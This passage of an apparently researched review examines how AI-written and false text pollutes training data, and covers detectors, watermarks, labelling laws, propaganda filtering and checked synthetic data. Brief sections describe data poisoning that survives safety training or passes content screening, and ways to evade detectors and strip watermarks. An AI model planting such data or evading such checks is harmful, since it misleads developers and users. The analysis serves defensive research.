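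This experiment provides little evidence about whether selection spreads false beliefs, because it measured reasoning, safety and answers to personality questions, and a popular post may be a harmless joke. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of misinformation. They also sorted the posts a second way, using a model to label conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait as junk. Training on that junk lowered Llama's science score by only nine points relative to its control, and the loss disappeared once a fifth of the text came from better posts. The posts most like information pollution therefore did less damage than the short, popular ones.

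### Loops that run through people's beliefs

An idea can also pass from one model to the next without anyone copying the first model's text. People may adopt the idea from a chatbot and later express it in their own words, leaving text for the next model to train on that no AI-text detector would flag. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that such a loop could make a whole population confident of something false.

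In one mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each round, they take new measurements and consult a shared chatbot whose only information comes from them. Each person treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion. They therefore count that opinion twice, report the result to the chatbot, and count the opinion again in later rounds.

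Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. If

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group has no chance of settling on exactly the true value. Confidence in the shared belief grows exponentially, while the evidence from new measurements only accumulates steadily, so early errors become permanent. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. If the product is below 1, the group is certain to reach the truth.

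The proof doesn't show how wrong the group will be, and an estimate that is off by even a tiny amount counts as false. It also assumes that the chatbot learns only from its users and that the users have no contact with one another. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, work against this error, but they leave open which effect is stronger.

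They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people began with differing views on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four questions, their views converged near one end of the scale. Since one model played every part, the result may reflect that model's tendencies more than the behavior of real people.

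The researchers looked for evidence from real use in 837,989 conversations on a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. They reasoned that if the loop exists, the variety of users' messages should fall faster after the site switches to a model trained on newer human data. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among those to GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures indicated a loss of variety, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

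The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at certain tasks and so attract more requests for them. People's messages to a chatbot are an imperfect record of their beliefs, and less varied messages aren't necessarily less accurate.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback loops among people and AI systems as one of three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. The other two are persuasion and manipulation, and cognitive offloading (letting AI do one's thinking). Yang and colleagues expect the three to amplify one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking claims is easier to persuade of one, and more likely to repeat it in text that a later model learns from.

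Yang and colleagues say that feedback loops already make ideas more alike and may also split people into groups with separate beliefs. *Doom Researching* (2026) offers some support for the claim about similarity, citing a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which using AI had a small homogenising effect. But AI could have that effect by giving many people similar suggestions, even if no later model learns from what they write. In the mathematical model in *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), the same feedback loop can improve knowledge, hold it steady or degrade it, depending on how heavily people rely on AI.

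### Which links researchers have observed

Chatbots changed people's beliefs in controlled experiments, and, separately, extra training on slanted news changed the output of small models. Researchers have not yet traced a claim from one model, through the people it persuades and the pages they write, into a later model.

The evidence is less clear for the selection theory's prediction that training on persuasive text makes a model more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of claims and arguments raised its persuasive effect modestly, by 0.3 standard deviations. In the much larger study by Hackenburg's team, training open models on earlier persuasive conversations made almost no difference.

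The link from belief to publication is the least studied. Neither Costello's team nor Qiu's measured how much people publish after a chatbot persuades them, or whether what they publish repeats the chatbot's errors.

Repeated selection over many rounds has so far been studied only in equations, image generators and simulations. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) comes closer to the web by putting generated text back into circulation under controlled conditions. Complete false claims appeared more often in later output, but with less explicit endorsement. Some were worded cautiously or attributed to others, so counting only endorsements would miss them.

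Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to test the human part of the loop, by randomly varying what their chatbots show different users over a long period. Outside researchers could run a smaller version with a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers. Either experiment would cover the link to publication only if it also tracked what participants later posted in public.

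## How developers and lawmakers try to keep training data clean

Developers can select training text by date, author, source or content, and can try to correct a finished model if false text gets through. Lawmakers have concentrated on authorship, requiring AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

### Text from before ChatGPT

The simplest defence is to use web snapshots from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. People wrote nearly all the text in these snapshots. A snapshot's date is better evidence of when a text was written than the date printed on the page, because a publisher can backdate an article but can't add it to an existing archive.

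The old snapshots also contain journalism from publishers that have since blocked crawlers. But a model trained only on them would have no information about later events. Live search could fill that gap, but it would expose the model's answers to the polluted pages that the developer had kept out of training. Old snapshots are more useful as a permanent human-written part of a larger corpus, since keeping the original data greatly slows or stops model collapse.

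These measures do nothing about falsehoods that people wrote. Chinese newspapers printed almost all of their government-scripted articles before ChatGPT existed, so a corpus with a 2022 cut-off would still include them.

### Detectors run over a crawl

A developer who wants newer text can run an AI-text detector over it. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 pages, and the detector catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It removes 90 AI pages and 9 human pages. Of the 901 pages left, 10 are by AI, so the AI share falls from 10% to 1.1%.

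In general, if p is the AI share before filtering, s the detection rate and q the false-positive rate, the share after filtering is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If 24% of the text were AI-generated, which is close to the latest estimate for Common Crawl, AI text would make up 3.1% of what remained after filtering with the same detector. If the detector caught only 70% of the AI text, that share would be 8.7%.

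If people wrote 90% of the 3.15 billion web documents that reached Olmo 3's mixing stage, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would discard about 28 million human-written documents. These losses could fall mostly on particular groups, such as people writing in a second language.

The filter would also remove harmless AI text more reliably than AI text whose author wanted it in the training data. A propagandist can test an article on a public detector and reword it until it passes, while a shop owner who used a chatbot to write a product description has no reason to bother.

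*SynthSentry* proposes scoring batches of documents instead of single pages, so that errors on individual documents average out. It measures the variety of the vocabulary, the supply of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They tend to disagree less about machine-written text. The score is the batch's distance from a sample of older human text:

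√[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f lists the batch's three measurements, μ lists their averages in the human sample, and Σ is a table of how much each one varies and how they vary together. A measurement that varies widely among human texts therefore counts for less.

The method's results come from very small tests. On text from four small language models, it separated machine-written from clean documents with scores between 0.81 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but each test had only 12 documents of each kind. The researchers also set the method to flag 5% of clean text, but with a simple threshold it flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents and no clean news. When they set the threshold for each type using a separate sample of 100 documents, every rate was between 4% and 7%. Most of these documents came from templates, so the rates may differ for real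 contracts and medical notes.

Computing time is another obstacle. Running the three models on one processor core took 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens. At that speed, screening a corpus the size of Olmo 3's training mix would take 22 to 42 million core-hours. Graphics processors would be much faster, and using the models only on borderline batches would cut computing time by about 62%.

The researchers also tested whether removing the flagged text helps a model. They hid eight invented facts in a small collection of documents that was 70% contaminated, trained a small model on it, and tested its recall of the facts. The model recalled all eight when the contamination was hand-written repetitive text, and seven when it came from a language model. Contamination had barely affected recall, so filtering had almost no room to improve it. When the researchers removed three-quarters of the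 collection, recall fell to six and five facts respectively, because the filter also deleted some of the documents that contained them.

This result doesn't show that contamination is harmless. The researchers attribute the lack of any loss to the small size of the collection, which meant the model saw each fact many times during training, however much other text surrounded it. The test does show the danger of setting a filter to remove more text than is contaminated.

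### Watermarks and signed records

Detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text, but AI companies can also add a signal, called a watermark, that marks the text as AI-generated. In one common method, before the model generates each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the model's vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and makes the green tokens slightly more probable. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

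About half the tokens in human text will be green by chance, so a 200-token passage will have about 100, with a standard deviation of about seven. If a watermarked passage has 140, it is 5.7 standard deviations above that average. Only about one in 130 million human-written passages would have that many by chance, so a watermark test can have a far lower false-positive rate than a detector.

Watermarking need not make the writing worse. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) tested SynthID, a Google watermark that also biases word choice with a secret key. They compared users' ratings across nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found no meaningful loss of quality.

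But the signal is easy to weaken. If someone has another model reword the passage, the green share might fall to 55%, or 110 tokens, a count that human text would reach about one time in twelve. The signal is also weak in short passages and in text that leaves no choice of words, such as quotations or lists of dates. A publisher can also use a model without a watermark. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first draft of the European Union's code of practice suggested building marks into the weights of open models (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone can download). But anyone who has the weights can also retrain them, which may remove the mark.

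A signed provenance record is data attached to a file, recording which tool made the file and when, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. These records suit photographs better than text, because anyone who copies a chatbot's answer and pastes it into a website leaves the record behind. Even if the website published the record, the software that extracts a page's main text for a corpus would normally discard it, so developers would have to read the record before extracting the text.

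### What labelling laws require

The European Union, China and California now have laws on marking AI content. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has the broadest rules on text. It requires AI providers to mark their systems' output, including text, in a machine-readable format and to make it detectable as artificial. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote.

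The European Commission explains that anyone who publishes AI text to inform people about matters of public interest has a separate duty to label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception makes sense for newspapers that use AI under supervision, but a propaganda site with a named editor could try to claim it too.

Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also says nobody has to label content published before the duties began, so the AI text already in web archives will stay unmarked.

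| Law | In force | What it requires for text | Main gap for training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | A machine-readable mark, and a visible label on some public-interest text | Older text, editing tools, and text that loses its mark |
| China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content | 1 September 2025 | A visible label, and a hidden one in the file's metadata | Copying text removes the metadata |
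| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, after a delay from 1 January | Nothing | Covers only images, video and audio |

China's measures also require online platforms to check files for hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. Users may ask for output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the AI company keeps a record for at least six months. California's law applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The 2025 amendment that delayed the law also added duties for large platforms, starting in January 2027.

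Companies can show that they comply with the EU's marking rules by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among those that signed the section for providers (European Commission, 2026).

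According to the law firm PLMJ, the code's methods include signed metadata and watermarks that are hard to remove, supplemented by logging. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news publishers, says signatories must also avoid deliberately removing existing metadata marks when their systems transform someone else's content, as far as technically feasible. That rule would not help with text that lost its metadata when someone copied it.

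Text is the hardest medium to mark. According to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, which seems to describe a draft of the code, providers may fall back on logging where neither metadata nor watermarks are reliable. Logging means keeping a record of a system's output so that the company can later confirm whether the system produced a passage. A developer cleaning a crawl would have to check billions of pages against the logs of every AI company, and a search for exact matches could miss reworded text.

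Watermarks would be easier to use if the leading companies' software could read one another's, because each company could then remove much of the others' text from a crawl. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names OpenAI and NVIDIA among Google's partners in promoting trust across platforms. But none of the three laws requires developers to leave marked text out of training, because lawmakers wrote them to inform people.

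### A human author can be wrong too

The main objection to filtering by authorship is that authorship is a poor guide to whether a text is true. If 20% of the AI pages and 10% of the human pages in the earlier 1,000-page example contain a false claim, the collection has 20 false AI pages and 90 false human ones, or 11% in all. If the detector is equally accurate on true and false pages, filtering leaves about 91 false pages among 901, or 10.1%.

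The developer has removed nine-tenths of the AI text but reduced the share of false content by less than one percentage point. About 80 of the 99 discarded pages were accurate. The developer might have discarded an engineer's accurate explanation that a chatbot had polished, while keeping all of a troll farm's hand-written articles.

The objection is weaker against filters meant to prevent model collapse, which can happen even when every page is true. Authorship is relevant to these filters, but it is still a rough guide, because a detector would probably flag both the rephrased web pages that helped models in experiments by Kang's team and the chatbot-written textbook chapters that were less useful.

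Records of origin could also help a developer avoid counting the same evidence several times. If a chatbot rewords one source into five articles, together they provide little more evidence than the source alone, and a developer who knew where they came from could keep one and drop the other four. This would require a record of which page each article drew on, but the laws require only a mark showing that AI produced the text.

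### Choosing by source

Developers can also judge text by the site that published it. If a corpus has n₁ passages with a false answer and n₂ with the accurate one, and the developer repeats each accurate passage w times, the simple model of competing claims gives the false answer a probability of

n₁ / (n₁ + w × n₂)

If a dataset has 250 false passages and 50 accurate ones, 83% of its passages are false. Repeating the accurate ones 2.5 times lowers this share to 67%, blocking sites that supply 200 of the false ones lowers it to 50%, and doing both lowers it to 29%. Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise text word for word, so *TildeOpen LLM* limits it to 2.5 times.

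*TildeOpen LLM* also describes the best-documented case of a developer filtering out propaganda. Tilde, a Latvian company, trained the model on 2 trillion tokens to serve 34 European languages. It first blocked sites on public and custom lists, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. Tilde's researchers say they left out the sanctioned sites because the law required it, not as an editorial choice.

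They then examined the remaining Russian text and still found strong anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda. To remove more of it, they sorted the Russian text into 200 topics using software that groups documents by the words they tend to share. They deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The researchers cite Russian law to justify deleting whole topics. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can face up to 15 years in prison, and the state also restricts what people may publish about LGBT rights. Russian web pages on these topics are therefore unusually likely to give only the government's view. Blocking state outlets can't correct that, because private citizens face the same penalties. Blocking these outlets also leaves in state wording that has spread to other sites, as it had in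 the Chinese corpus Waight's team examined.

Because a topic filter doesn't distinguish propaganda from criticism of it, it would delete an exiled journalist's report on the war along with a state broadcaster's, and an accurate history of the Soviet Union along with a distorted one. The researchers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from discussion forums. They rely on the other languages in the corpus to cover the deleted subjects from a wider range of viewpoints. That should work for the war in Ukraine, but less well for local Russian history that people rarely write about in other languages.

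Nobody has measured whether the filter changed the model's answers. The researchers lacked the resources to train a second model without the filter, and they did not formally test the model for political bias. They warn that the model may still sometimes reproduce Russian propaganda. With fewer resources, researchers could train two small models on the Russian text, one with the deleted topics and one without, and ask both the same questions.

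### Checking the content

A developer could try to check whether the text itself is true. Research on this defence mostly concerns synthetic data, where a model generates many answers and a checker selects which ones to keep. The checker can be a person, another model or a program that tests each answer.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the checker has to be. Suppose a share p of the generated answers is wrong, and the checker keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The answers that remain are mostly correct if

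(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ

which means that p must be below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Without a checker, φ and ψ are equal and the limit is 50%. A checker that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the limit to 75%. If 700 of 1,000 answers are wrong, this checker keeps 270 correct answers and 210 wrong ones, so a model that learns the majority answer learns the correct one.

The same formula applies to the example in which 60% of new diagnoses repeat an earlier model's error. To prevent the next model from learning that error, the checker would only need to keep wrong diagnoses less than two-thirds as often as correct ones. In the idealised case that Feng and colleagues analysed, with two possible answers and unlimited data, the trained model is perfectly accurate below this limit and always wrong above it, but the accuracy of real models changes more gradually.

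Checking a model's answers adds information because a model can produce a correct answer without rating it above the wrong ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, for small matrices. Its single best guess was right 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the candidate it rated most highly was right only 19% of the time.

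A model trained on 10 million unchecked answers from an earlier model performed worse than the earlier model. Training only on the correct answers nearly doubled accuracy. Checkers that let some wrong answers through also helped if they were accurate enough.

A model that writes better does not necessarily select better training data. When Feng and colleagues tested ways of selecting news summaries written by Llama 2 for use in training, selection by the more capable Llama 3 helped about as little as random selection, while Llama 2's own selection helped more. They suggest that Llama 2 tended to choose examples that were easy to learn from. Selecting summaries by comparing them with professionally written ones worked best, but web pages don't come with a correct version for comparison.

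The longer-term problem is that a model learns its checker's mistakes. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a regression model that repeatedly trains on its own checked output. The checker accepts data that roughly agree with its beliefs, and the centre of those beliefs may differ from the truth. If D₀ is the average squared distance between the first model and this centre, the distance after k rounds is at most

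ρ²ᵏ × D₀ + sampling noise

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.8, ten rounds leave only about 1% of the original squared distance. The noise also disappears if each round uses more data than the last without limit, so the model ends up believing what the checker believes. A stricter checker gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

Early on, a slightly biased checker can still improve the model, because removing the worst output reduces random error by more than the bias adds. The gains later level off or reverse. Yi and colleagues saw these early gains in a generator of handwritten digits that started with 500 real images. In each round, a checker trained on 60,000 images kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's output. After 40 rounds, the generator's error score had fallen to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images.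 With weaker checkers, progress stopped early or reversed. In similar work on mathematical reasoning, *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance rose and then fell when each round used the same amount of filtered data, and held up better when the amount grew.

For computer code and mathematics, a developer can use a checker with very little bias, such as a test program or proof software. Most claims on the web have no comparable checker. A model that checks the freezer article may have learned about helmets from the same web. A checker that has learned mostly from state-coordinated media may reject accurate criticism of a government. If several companies used the same checking model, their chatbots would probably drift towards the same mistakes. The theory comes from simple regression, and Yi and colleagues caution that language may have no single "true model". The theory therefore describes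 the direction of drift, but not how fast a commercial chatbot would drift.

Harmful data can also pass content screening, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

### Correction after pretraining

Post-training can correct errors in a model that has already learned from polluted text, without the cost of retraining it from scratch. A developer writes examples of good answers on the affected subject and trains the model to prefer them. This works best when the developer knows what is wrong. General safety training, for example, did not remove the false comparisons that Zhang's team had planted.

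The language of the examples matters too. In the Llama experiments, post-training in Chinese weakened the slant more than post-training in English did. A company that tests and corrects its chatbot mainly in English could therefore leave a slant in place for people who use it in other languages. To find it, the company would have to ask the same questions in many languages and have people who know the subject compare the answers.

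Correction also makes the company's staff the checkers. Their examples can remove a slant or replace it with the staff's own, and a disputed political question may have no agreed answer to train towards.

### What developers disclose

Leading commercial developers publish little about how they keep training data clean. The 2025 reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 describe data filtering in only a few sentences and give no figures for how much AI-written text the companies removed. Open developers publish more. The published filtering steps for Olmo 3, for example, include none aimed at AI-written text.

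Tilde's researchers believe they were the first to filter state propaganda from training data in this way. Other companies may do so without announcing it, since a list of blocked sites would show propagandists which new addresses to register and could start political arguments over the sites on it. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a list of sources doesn't show what the filters missed. A company could reveal more, at little risk, by publishing the estimated share of AI text in its corpus before and after filtering, and its detector's error rates in each language.
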